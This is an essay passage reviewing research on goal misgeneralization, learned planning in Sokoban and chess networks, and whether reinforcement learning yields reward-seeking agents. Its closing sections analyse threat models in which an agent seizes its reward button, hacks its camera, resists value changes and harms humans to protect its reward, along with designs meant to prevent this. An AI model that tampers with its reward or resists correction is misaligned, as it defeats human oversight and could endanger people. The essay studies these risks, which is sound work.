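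In a third game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the ones it already had. The agent seemed to treat keys much more as an end than as a means of opening chests.

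These results count strongly against the selection argument, since the reward was correct in every case and the agents had learned to earn it. They don't show that any of the agents was a mesa-optimizer. A network that moved right unless something was in the way would behave exactly like the CoinRun agent, without searching or representing a goal. Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization, and that goal misgeneralization and mesa-optimization can each occur without the other.

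Their formal definition of goal misgeneralization also relies only on behavior. It compares how probable an agent's path would be if it came from something pursuing one of a set of possible rewards with how probable it would be if it came from a "device" that follows a fixed rule. In a simple grid, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was an agent, and 0.0674 for a policy that had memorized a route and got lost when its starting point moved. This distinguishes competent pursuit of the wrong goal from plain failure, but it can't show whether the competent behavior comes from search or from a very good set of habits.

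Later work has mostly been about prevention. Langosco and colleagues had already found that misgeneralization fell greatly when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coin over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere. The agent needed more variety in a maze where the reward was cheese near the top right corner. It kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

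*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains part of this mathematically. Training normally aims at a high average score. Suppose the coin is somewhere unusual in 1% of levels, and an agent that always runs right misses it in those levels. The agent still gets 99% of the available reward, and training may never improve on that. *Regret* is the difference between what a policy earns on a level and the most that any policy could earn there. This agent's largest regret is the full value of a coin, so minimizing the largest regret rules out this agent. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training only approximately maximizes the average score, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest regret. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on random levels, though they didn't always find a policy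 that minimized the largest regret. Presumably these methods wouldn't help if both goals led to the same behavior on every available level.

So the training objective does shape what a network learns, and people can often improve the result by changing the objective or the examples. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, found the same for networks that had to consult tools before answering a question. Rewarding the final answer produced a different way of making decisions than rewarding the intermediate steps. To identify how the networks made decisions, they found situations in which candidate algorithms would disagree and checked which candidate each network's choices most resembled. A close match doesn't identify a unique internal algorithm, as they note, so one has to look inside a network to find out whether it is searching.

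### Planning in a Sokoban network

Some of the best evidence about search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push every box in a small walled grid onto a marked target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have studied DRC, a 2019 network design that learns the game by reinforcement learning. Its designers gave it neither a simulator of the game nor a search procedure. But it meets two of the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues thought would favor search, because it has a memory and trains on a varied set of about 900,000 levels.

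Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They studied an agent that pushes boxes onto targets, using probes on its network's activity to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, these predictions looked like routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent were using the time to improve its plan.

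They then tried changing the plan in specially designed levels where the agent could take a short route or a long one and normally took the short one. They altered its internal activity to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. When they did this in the network's last layer, the agent walked the long way 98.8% of the time. A similar change made it push a box the long way 80.6% of the time. Random changes of about the same size succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time, respectively. This is strong evidence that the agent acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker and consists mainly of examples in which the decoded plan starts along a blocked route and then switches to a better one.

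In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguish having a plan from searching for one. A plan is a sequence of future actions. A search generates several candidate plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. They found clear evidence of plans, and could predict the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The agent sometimes walks in circles before making an irreversible move, and its plan changes 60% faster while it does so. But they found no sign that the network holds several plans at once or represents how good a plan is. They concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search in their sense.

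A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explained much of the mechanism. The network builds pieces of path forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last few steps, which leaves room for an alternative. When paths conflict, the one with the strongest activity suppresses the others. Erasing the stored activity in the 59 channels that hold these paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 channels that don't.

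It is hard to say whether this makes the network a mesa-optimizer. It tests alternatives and discards those that fail, which is much more than a bottle cap or a simple habit does. But by definition, a mesa-optimizer scores its options against an objective represented inside the network. The strength of a path's activity might be such a score, but nobody has shown that it measures how good the finished plan would be.

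Even if we call it a search, we don't know exactly what it is a search for, because the red-door problem applies here too. Getting boxes onto targets is the natural answer, since the paths end at the targets, but other goals would have earned the same reward in training. Bush and colleagues tried levels with extra boxes, with walls that appeared and disappeared, and even with no agent, but none of these changes distinguishes between those goals. It would be informative to take one network and study both how it plans, as in the Sokoban studies, and where it goes when the reward moves, as in the CoinRun experiment.

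### Look-ahead in a chess network

The guess about chess was at least partly right. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. The network alone has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, and it turns a board position into a probability for each legal move (*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, 2025). *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that, on suitable puzzles, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead from this network's activity with 92% accuracy. Activity on the square where that later move would land was also unusually important for the network's choice of current move.

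This test differs somewhat from the one Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. They meant a network that learns from the reward alone, while Leela's network trains to imitate the results of the engine's tree search. Representing one good line of play a couple of turns deep is also much less than searching a tree.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. They read off which move the network would choose if it stopped at each successive layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. The network showed the usual signs of look-ahead in these puzzles too. Most of the correct moves began a line that sacrificed material, and in 68.3% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. The later layers seemed to favor safety. When Sandmann and colleagues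 adjusted the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong in this way.

The network learns to match the training search rather than to solve puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the same positions, it devoted an average of 93.1% of its effort to the correct move. The training objective would therefore have rewarded the correct move if these positions had come up in training, but they probably never did. The network's preference for safe moves works well in ordinary games, and it carried over to positions where it was a mistake.

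This complicates the claim that a mesa-optimizer's behavior follows its mesa-objective, because that claim assumes the search controls the output. In Leela's network, something like a search finds the winning move, but a general preference for caution overrides it. It would be odd to say that the network is pursuing safety instead of victory, because a separate part of it estimates the chance of winning, and in 97.0% of these puzzles that part rated the position after the correct move above the one after the move the network chose.

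## What does reward do to a network during training?

Leela's network learned by imitating a search, but the agents that ran past the coin learned from reward, as do language models in the later stages of training. In the standard algorithms, reward is a multiplier in a formula for changing the network's parameters, although people who expect such systems to pursue reward often picture it as something the system gets. The formula is simple enough to work through by hand.

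### The update rule

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described a family of algorithms named REINFORCE. The simplest version changes the parameters like this after each action:

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for all of the network's parameters, and the arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old one. The network observed situation s and took action a, and π(a|s) is the probability it gave to that action in that situation. The network picks its actions at random according to these probabilities, so it tries different things.

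The last term, ∇log π(a|s), is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the logarithm of the action's probability would rise if that parameter rose. Moving the parameters in proportion to this list makes the action more probable in that situation. The reward R and the learning rate α scale the move. If R is negative, the parameters move the opposite way and the action becomes less probable.

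The smallest example has two actions, A and B, and a single parameter called a *logit*. The probability of A is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

so a logit of 0 gives A a probability of 0.5. In this case, ∇log π works out to 1 − p if the network chose A and to −p if it chose B. Suppose it chooses A, the reward is 1 and α is 1. The logit then rises by

1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

and the probability of A goes from 0.5 to about 0.62. If the network chooses A again and the reward is again 1, the logit rises by a further 0.38, and the probability reaches about 0.71. The second step is smaller because A was already the more probable choice.

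Other rewards for that first choice of A would have had these effects:

| Reward | New logit | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

The network doesn't have to observe R for this to work. In Williams's description, a signal carries the reward to every unit, but the units use it to adjust their weights, not to compute their outputs. The network in this example couldn't represent its reward, because it consists of one number, which encodes the probability of A. It will still end up choosing A almost every time if A keeps earning reward.

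Williams also proved that the average update points in a direction that increases expected reward. Suppose that A always earns 1 and B always earns 0. The network chooses A half the time, which raises the logit by 0.5, and chooses B the other half, which changes nothing, so the average rise is 0.25. Expected reward here is p, and its slope with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which is also 0.25 at a logit of 0. The average update therefore follows the slope of expected reward, even though the algorithm never computes that slope.

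### The robot and the button

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner uses this mechanism to argue that reinforcement learning will not, in general, produce *reward optimizers*, contrary to a common expectation about advanced AI. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that earns a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward with the task undone over getting the task done without reward. The definition concerns only choices, so a reward optimizer need not represent reward internally or search for ways to get it.

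Turner starts with the example of a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. The person was probably thinking things like "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it would be fun to see everyone", and few of these thoughts were about reward. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the same process would have strengthened that thought, and enough repetitions could produce someone who cares mainly about reward. Turner accepts that this can happen but sees no reason to treat it as the normal result.

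Turner suggests calling reward the "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" makes people think of pleasure. In his main example, someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Suppose the robot learns what the button does. Its motive for pressing the button seems obvious if we say that doing so would give it reward, but if we say that doing so would alter the robot so that it pressed the button more often, it is much less clear why a robot with trash-collecting habits would want to.

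Turner adds that a robot intelligent enough to plan for tidy rooms would have a reason not to press the button, because it could foresee that doing so would turn it into a robot that presses buttons while trash piles up. His collaborator Quintin Pope remarks that such a robot would probably still want control of the button, to stop people from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. So even if Turner is right, he has ruled out only one motive for seizing the button.

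Renaming reward makes the assumption in the usual story easier to see, but it can't tell us what the robot's network contains. To see what the update would strengthen, we can give the two-action network some inputs. Let one input be 1 when trash is in view and another be 1 when the wall is blue, with 0 otherwise. Each has a weight, and the logit for "grab" is the sum of the weights of the inputs that are on. Both weights start at 0. For a network like this, Williams's rule changes each weight after a grab by

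α · R · (1 − p) · x

where x is the value of the input. The robot grabs some trash in a blue room, and the person presses the button for a reward of 1. Both weights rise by 0.5. The probability of grabbing is now 0.73 if the robot sees trash against a blue wall. It is 0.62 for trash against a white wall, and also 0.62 for a blue wall with no trash.

The blue wall had no influence on the robot's choice because its weight was 0, but the update gave it some influence. This explains a correction Turner made to the essay in November 2022. He had written that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but an update can also create a new influence.

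Some people ask why the robot wouldn't think early in training about how to get reward. Turner answers with the example of a blue room, asking why it wouldn't think about how to get a blue wall, and why anyone would single out either possibility. The arithmetic supports him in that the rule doesn't favor thoughts about reward, but it doesn't disfavor them either. If part of the network became active whenever a button press was likely, the rule would treat it like any other input and raise its weight by 0.5.

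More varied training, with trash in rooms of other colors and blue rooms without trash, would weaken the influence of the blue wall but not that of an accurate reward predictor, which would be right in all of those rooms. What the network learns therefore depends heavily on whether it already has such a predictor when the rewards arrive. Turner assumed in 2022 that it wouldn't, but later dropped that assumption for language models.

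### Whose objective the textbooks describe

Turner later separated three claims in his essay: that reward is not *by definition* what a trained system pursues, that reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals, and that reinforcement learning won't produce systems that primarily optimize the reward signal.

The one-parameter network was trained by reinforcement learning and contains nothing that represents reward, so it can't be true by definition that every network trained this way pursues reward. This claim is modest, but it is worth proving mathematically because many standard descriptions of the field appear to contradict it.

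Turner opens with a quotation from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, which defines the subject as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal" and gives maximizing total reward over the long run as the agent's sole objective. *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter in a different textbook, similarly describes an agent that must work out what to do "given its goal of maximizing accumulated reward". Turner believed this while writing his doctorate, and he thinks many experts still do.

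The definitions are reasonable if "agent" means the entire learner, including the rule that updates the network. By Williams's theorem, that learner tends towards higher expected reward. But once training stops, engineers deploy the policy without the update rule, so a description of the whole learner may not be true of the policy alone. *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* also describes reward as the primary basis for altering the policy, which is very close to Turner's account of what reward does.

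The ambiguity matters in practice. Turner says that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner with considerable influence on AI policy, told an alignment workshop that reinforcement learning trains reward maximizers, and was incredulous when Turner disagreed. One of Turner's readers suspected a misunderstanding, with Bengio describing what training searches for and Turner describing what the policy does after training. Turner replied that Bengio had clearly meant trained policies in situations outside their training, though he added that Bengio had later seemed to retreat from this.

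A better argument for the opposing view comes from one reply to Turner, which points out that the researchers who design the algorithms are trying to build systems that maximize reward functions. They compare methods by how much reward the resulting policies earn, how much data and computing power the methods need, and how many different games they can handle. They keep using the methods that do well and drop the rest. The field might therefore be getting steadily better at producing reward maximizers, even if no single update specifically favors a reward maximizer.

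The reply predicts that a policy trained with Dreamer, a powerful general-purpose method, to find cheese in a maze would look more like a maximizer of cheese-finding than the agents Langosco and colleagues trained. Langosco and colleagues needed only an algorithm good enough to produce agents they could study, whereas Dreamer's developers were trying hard to build something that maximizes.

This is a good reason to expect newer algorithms to misgeneralize less in tests like the coin experiment. But researchers can't tell from scores alone whether a policy pursues reward or whatever earned the reward in their tests, which is the same gap as in the selection argument. If a policy reliably found cheese in every new maze, that would be evidence that it seeks cheese. To show that it was a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, someone would have to offer it reward without cheese.

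### Reward and utility

Turner thinks of a reward as an event that changes a network, and of a reward function as closer to a schedule for reinforcing behavior than to a statement of what is good. He thinks it is usually a mistake to read a reward function like a *utility function*, as he says most practitioners do. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to show how good they are relative to one another. Read this way, a reward for putting the trash away would show how good it is to have the trash put away.

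Adding 10 to the utility of every outcome changes no preferences, because choices depend only on how the outcomes compare. But adding 10 to every reward can change what a network learns. Suppose that in the two-action example A earns 11 and B earns 10, and the logit starts again at 0, so the first choice is equally likely to be either action. If the network chooses A, the logit rises to 5.5 and the probability of A to 0.996. If it chooses B, the logit falls to −5 and the probability of B rises to 0.993. A still earns more than B, but the random first choice now nearly determines which action the network will keep choosing.

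The full form of Williams's rule corrects this by subtracting a *baseline* b from the reward, so that R − b replaces R. The baseline is often a running average of past rewards. With a baseline of 10.5, choosing A raises the logit by 0.25. Choosing B also raises it by 0.25, because the reward of 10, which reinforced B when there was no baseline, is now below the baseline and pushes the network away from B. This fits Turner's view that a reward has no fixed meaning as a measure of goodness and matters through the change it makes.

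However, the average update is the same in all of these versions. Without the baseline, it is half of 5.5 minus half of 5, or 0.25, the same as with the original rewards of 1 and 0. So on average, only the differences between rewards matter, as with utilities. It seems fair to read the reward function as a ranking that the *learner* follows on average, but it would be a mistake to assume that the trained policy contains that ranking.

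In many current algorithms, a critic like the one Langosco and colleagues examined supplies the baseline. The critic represents expected reward, but it affects the policy only through the updates, and the policy can act without it. When the two share part of a network, however, the policy can also use features that predict reward.

Whether a reward function represents a goal also depends on why someone wrote it. Turner mentions *reward shaping* as the clearest case where practitioners don't treat reward as a measure of value. In reward shaping, engineers give extra reward for steps towards a task to speed up learning. Verma's small reward for putting an answer in the required format works like this, since nobody wants well-formatted wrong answers for their own sake. But a reward of 1 for a correct answer does express what the engineers want. Turner's claim that realistic reward functions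 don't represent goals is right about how they act on a network, but too sweeping about what people use them to express.

The reward hypothesis is the idea that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of some reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) specifies the conditions that goals must meet for this to be true. Where the hypothesis holds, a goal can be written as a reward function, but a network trained on that function would not necessarily have that goal.

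*Reinforcement Learning* opens by quoting a hypothesis by Silver and others that reward is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. The same distinction applies here, because reward might drive training towards intelligent behavior whether or not the resulting system pursues reward. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with Turner's view.

*Two notions of a goal* (2025) accepts that agents typically don't learn to pursue reward itself, but objects to treating reward as merely a mechanism for shaping dispositions. It distinguishes target states from success metrics, and holds that people acquire most of their target states through feedback. A reward function can be the standard by which training counts as successful without being something the policy pursues. This seems to describe a reward that engineers chose with care better than Turner's account does, and it is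 consistent with the update rule.

### Whether the argument was new

In a comment on Turner's essay, one of Hubinger's coauthors said their 2019 paper already contained the essay's basic point. The coauthor said they had understood all along that training affects a network by reinforcing computations, and that much of the paper would make no sense otherwise. In particular, its scenario of a network deceiving the training process requires the network to understand how training would change it.

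The coauthor then asked how two descriptions differed. In both, a reward function affects behavior only through reinforcement and doesn't encode the model's goal, but it counts as an "objective" in only one of them.

Turner answered that the word "objective" does harm. The 2019 paper consistently uses it for reward functions, and he said he would not have written it that way if he had fully absorbed the point about reinforcement. He compared it to calling a blue cake red. He also complained that people kept telling him his point was obvious and then making the mistakes it should have prevented. The coauthor replied that, if so, Turner's essay hadn't conveyed the idea to those people any better than the paper had. After rereading Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward*, Turner conceded that at least some people had understood these points before him.

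The two sides agree on the mechanism, and calling a network's reward function an objective doesn't change how the network will behave. The vocabulary does affect which problems people work on. The 2019 framework treats choosing a good base objective, called outer alignment, as a problem in its own right. Turner advises researchers to stop looking for reward functions that would be safe to maximize, because he doesn't expect to get a system that maximizes them. He would rather ask what kinds of thinking a given series of rewards will produce.

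That advice goes beyond what the 2019 paper implied. Hubinger and colleagues argued that a trained network's objective might differ from its reward, while Turner predicts that it probably will. If Turner is wrong, it becomes important again to know which rewards are safe to maximize. Even if he is right, the content of the reward matters, because a robot rewarded for hiding trash under the carpet would develop the habit of hiding trash.

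### What convergence theorems guarantee

In a note added in 2023, Turner limited his argument to *model-free policy gradient* methods, such as REINFORCE and its widely used successor PPO. These methods adjust a policy directly from the rewards its actions earn, without using a model of how the environment will respond. By contrast, a program that predicts the reward each plan would bring and carries out the best one does have reward as its target, because someone built it to choose that way. The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent explicitly designed to maximize reward. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward if it could, but he knows of no real training method that approaches AIXI as the method improves.

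A more serious challenge comes from *convergence theorems*, which show that certain learning algorithms reach a policy that earns the most reward possible, under certain conditions. Turner's example is value iteration, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every state of the world. If one state brings a huge reward, the states next to it gain value because they lead there, and each later pass spreads the gain to states one step further away. Eventually the values settle, and the agent always heads for the most valuable state within reach.

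Suppose taking some drug would be extremely rewarding, but the drug is on the other side of the world. Value iteration would pass the drug's value back, state by state, to your current state, and you would set off to get the drug. Such an agent would meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. If the theorems applied to real training, they would be a strong argument against him.

Turner replies that the theorems don't apply to real learners "even in spirit", because real learners don't meet the conditions. The theorems assume thorough exploration, but a robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. Most people never try cocaine, and their learning doesn't force them to. Similarly, a robot that has never pressed its own reward button has never had an update in favor of pressing it.

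In the two-action network, the result of training depends heavily on exploration. Action A, collecting trash, earns a reward of 1, and action B, pressing the button, earns 10. Suppose the network currently chooses A with probability 0.999. The average update favors B because its reward is larger, but there is about a 91% chance that the network never tries B in the next 100 choices, in which case every update makes A slightly more probable. If the network instead chose B on the first of those choices, the probability of B would rise from 0.001 to about 0.96.

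Turner is right that a guarantee about averages, or about training that goes on forever, can be a poor guide to a particular training run. But "even in spirit" is too strong, because over 10,000 choices instead of 100, the chance of never trying B falls to about 9%. Engineers can do runs this long in a simulation, where a robot can destroy itself repeatedly without any real damage, or in a test environment that resets after each attempt, where a language model can try out bad ideas.

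To prevent early accidents, Turner advises keeping the button away from the AI until it can understand what pressing it would do. This is sensible, but it means his conclusion depends partly on how carefully people set up the training.

Another limit of the theorems also supports Turner's argument. Value iteration stores a separate entry for each state, while a network has to generalize to situations it hasn't encountered. A proof that a policy maximizes reward in one environment doesn't establish what it will do in another where maximizing reward and doing the task require different actions.

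### The part that is a prediction

The claim that reinforcement learning won't produce systems that primarily optimize the reward signal is therefore empirical. A narrower claim, in the same reply that described researchers as pursuing reward, would be safe: a policy trained by current methods does not *necessarily* act to maximize its reward function. Turner predicts that reward will be at most a secondary value, because by the time a system comes to care about reward, it will already care about other things, such as putting trash away. He says he holds this model weakly.

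Turner's main evidence comes from human beings, but it doesn't clearly support him. He argues that people learn to care about things like dogs, and that these values keep them from giving up everything for direct stimulation of the brain's reward system. But he says in a footnote that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. This is almost exactly the choice he uses to define a reward optimizer. He adds that he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal and doesn't think they are the same, so the example may not count against him. Until someone works out that relation, though, the human case can't count for much in his favor either.

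Turner raises another difficulty for his own argument. If a system trains on many tasks, from solving mazes to writing sonnets, all of them could strengthen thoughts about reward, while only mazes strengthen thoughts about mazes. He answers that this training selects equally hard for systems that simply do the various activities. That is true of the scores, but it doesn't tell us which of the two a network would learn more easily.

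Testing the prediction also requires deciding what would count as pursuing reward. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay favorably, complained that "maximizing reward" could refer to several different things. The same ambiguity arose in a discussion elsewhere of a model whose reward was the number of times the letter "e" appeared in its output. One participant held that a model that searched for outputs full of e's would be a letter-e maximizer and not a reward maximizer. Another saw no difference, since the reward was the number of e's. The first explained that by "reward function" they meant the piece of code, and suggested that they would both agree if they used the same definition. The second replied that a function can have many implementations, so it makes no sense to tie it to one piece of code, and still held that the model was indistinguishable from a reward maximizer.

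An experiment could distinguish the two kinds of maximizer. Suppose an engineer changes the code to count a's instead, lets the model see the change, and doesn't train it further. A model that pursues e's would keep producing e's, while a model that pursues a high number from the code would switch to a's.

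## When might a trained system come to pursue reward itself?

Some systems would switch to a's in that experiment because engineers built them to plan for reward. These systems pursue their training objective by design. Others might come to pursue theirs during training, even though the update rule doesn't require it.

### Planning for reward by design

The purest example is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards, and discards those that conflict with its experience so far. It then scores each possible policy by adding up, over the remaining programs,

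2^(−length of program) × total reward the program predicts for the policy

and acts on the policy with the highest score. The first factor gives shorter programs more weight.

Suppose AIXI controls a tidying robot and only two programs fit its experience so far. The second is two bits longer than the first, so it gets a quarter of the first's weight. In the first program, tidying earns a reward of 1 and nothing else earns any. In the second, tidying earns 1 because a person then presses a reward button, and seizing the button would earn 10. With weights of 4 and 1, tidying scores 4 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 5 and seizing the button scores 4 × 0 + 1 × 10 = 10. AIXI would therefore seize the button, even though it gives more weight to the program in which doing so earns nothing.

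No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to evaluate infinitely many programs. Its practical relatives are *model-based* agents, which learn a model of how their surroundings respond to their actions and use it to compare plans. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) argues that a reinforcement-learning agent that plans for reward has, by default, an incentive to gain arbitrary power and intervene in how its reward is provided, if it can make success likely.

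A planner can use a reward function without wanting to tamper with it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies which designs give an agent a reason to tamper. Suppose a tidying robot could rewrite its reward function to return 100 whatever happens. If it ranks plans by the reward it will receive, it will rate the rewrite highly. If it instead applies its current reward function to the future it predicts, the rewrite earns nothing because the room is still untidy. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, call the second design current-RF (reward function) optimization. It doesn't stop a robot from interfering with the information its reward function receives, such as a camera picture, so Everitt and his coauthors have a separate design principle for that.

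Turner and the pseudonymous writer Gwern disagree about whether AlphaZero pursues reward. AlphaZero is a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays Go and chess by combining a neural network with a tree search. Turner doesn't think reward is its target, because the search relies on the network's learned estimates, which might track something that merely correlated with winning. Gwern replies that a long enough search reaches the actual ends of games, where the true result replaces the estimates, so the network only saves time. Gwern also points out that such programs give up territory or pieces when ahead to make a win more certain. A program that valued pieces for their own sake wouldn't do this.

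Gwern seems right about an unlimited search, though a real search stops early and its results depend on the network's errors. But this dispute doesn't settle whether such a program would pursue reward over victory. AlphaZero plans over board positions, and its model of the game doesn't include the computer that records the score, so its search can't evaluate plans for getting the reward without winning.

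Engineers can also make a system search for reward when it runs, even if its network doesn't pursue reward. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes several answers, a second model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score.

### A learner inside the learner

Turner limited his argument to model-free methods, but Gwern objects that it fails even for these, because the policy they produce may itself contain a model of its environment and use it to pursue reward. This could result from *meta-learning*, in which a slow training process produces a network that can learn quickly while it runs.

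In Gwern's example, only one of two levers gives a reward. An experimenter uses REINFORCE to train a simple network with no input until it always pulls the left lever. The experimenter then stops the training and moves the reward to the right lever. The network keeps pulling left, because it has learned a habit and has no way to detect the change.

A network with memory can be given its past rewards as input and trained while the levers are swapped many times. If the levers are swapped again after training stops, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times, gets no reward, and switches to the other. Its parameters haven't changed, but during training it learned to treat a run of failures as evidence of a swap.

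We can calculate how many failures in a row should make the network switch levers. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the network's record so far supports odds of 99 to 1 that it is pulling the good one. A failure is four times as likely with the bad lever, so each failure divides the odds by 4. The odds are about 1.5 to 1 after three failures in a row and about 0.4 to 1 after four, so the network should switch after the fourth (ignoring the small chance of another swap in the meantime).

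This refutes the inference that an algorithm that doesn't plan for reward can only produce networks that don't either. But the network may not be planning. Gwern notes that once training has solved the problem, a one-line rule could replace the network: stay with the current lever while recent rewards are high, otherwise switch. The rule uses no model of the levers, and an observer might not be able to distinguish it from a network that does. The levers also don't offer a choice between reward and a separate task, because getting reward is the only task.

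The set-up also has two features that training often lacks. The rewards appear in the network's input, and the rewarded action changes so often that no fixed habit works. By contrast, the agents in the coin experiment received only images of the game and were trained on levels where running right always worked.

A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (2025) supports the part of Gwern's argument about models. It applies to agents that can achieve many different goals on request with a limited failure rate. To find out how likely an action is to lead to a certain state, an experimenter offers the agent two options: start with action a and then make the transition happen at most k times in n attempts, or start with action b and make it happen more than k times. If the true probability is 30% and n is 100, a competent agent should change its choice when k is around 30. Its choices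 therefore reveal the probability, and repeating this for every transition recovers a model of the environment. The theorem holds however the agent was trained, so a model-free method could produce such an agent. But these agents take their goals from whoever makes the request, so the theorem can't show that an agent with a world model will use it to pursue reward.

Gwern has written that a model-free algorithm *may* learn something that optimizes reward, and a model-based one may learn something that does not. The levers support this claim. Elsewhere Gwern makes the stronger claim that reward is the optimization target for humans and language models, which would need evidence about both.

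### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently capable agent would probably come to pursue its reward signal even if its designers had found a perfect measure of what they wanted. Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

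In one thought experiment, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera points at the box, software reads the number in the picture, and an agent receives that number as reward. Two hypotheses explain all of the agent's past rewards equally well. The reward is the number on the box according to the *distal* model, and the number in the camera's picture according to the *proximal* model.

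The agent can test the distal and proximal models by holding a piece of paper in front of the camera. If the box displays 0.6 and the paper has a 1 on it, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.6, the number on the box, and the proximal model predicts 1, the number the camera sees. The agent receives 1, as the proximal model predicted. From then on, an agent that plans for reward would try to control what the camera sees and prevent anyone from interfering.

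The argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes paying for useful information.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. Experiments to test the two models are cheap.
5. The actions available to it make it possible to gain lasting control over its reward.
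6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent, such as humanity, at any game it is possible to win.

A small calculation shows how the second and fourth assumptions work. Suppose ordinary work yields a reward of 0.7 per step, controlling the camera would yield 1, and the agent gives the proximal model a probability of only 1%. With 10,000 steps to go, finding out whether that model is right is worth about 0.01 × 0.3 × 10,000 = 30 units of reward, while a one-step test gives up at most 0.7. Cohen contrasts this with an agent that shouldn't bother with a test, because it cares about only its next five rewards and considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other.

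Cohen thinks the third assumption fails for a chess program. "Reward comes from winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that includes the Earth and a computer simulating the game, so the program would never investigate the more complex one. An agent that does varied work in the real world has to model computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

One of the podcast's hosts suggested covering the camera several times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that someone would have to send that message, perhaps with a button, and "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button" would then fit all the evidence. But he thinks enough complications like this might make the proximal model too complex for the agent to consider, and he would like people to investigate this.

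He has also worked on designs that would violate the fifth assumption. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes BoMAI, an agent that maximizes reward only within the current episode, which ends when its human operator leaves a sealed room. Gaining power outside the room would then be useless to it, but the agent also has to believe this. As with the red doors, past experience doesn't settle the matter, because a world model whose predictions have all been correct so far might still predict a high reward for tricking the operator into starting a process that later alters the computer's memory.

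If all six assumptions hold, the agent would go to extremes to secure its reward. University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent whose reward depends on its camera detecting a smile. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person to the camera, and might then eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph. Cohen says such an agent would keep using energy to make its reward more secure, even if this only cut the chance of losing it from one in a million to one in ten million. In The Decoder, he and Hutter say that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

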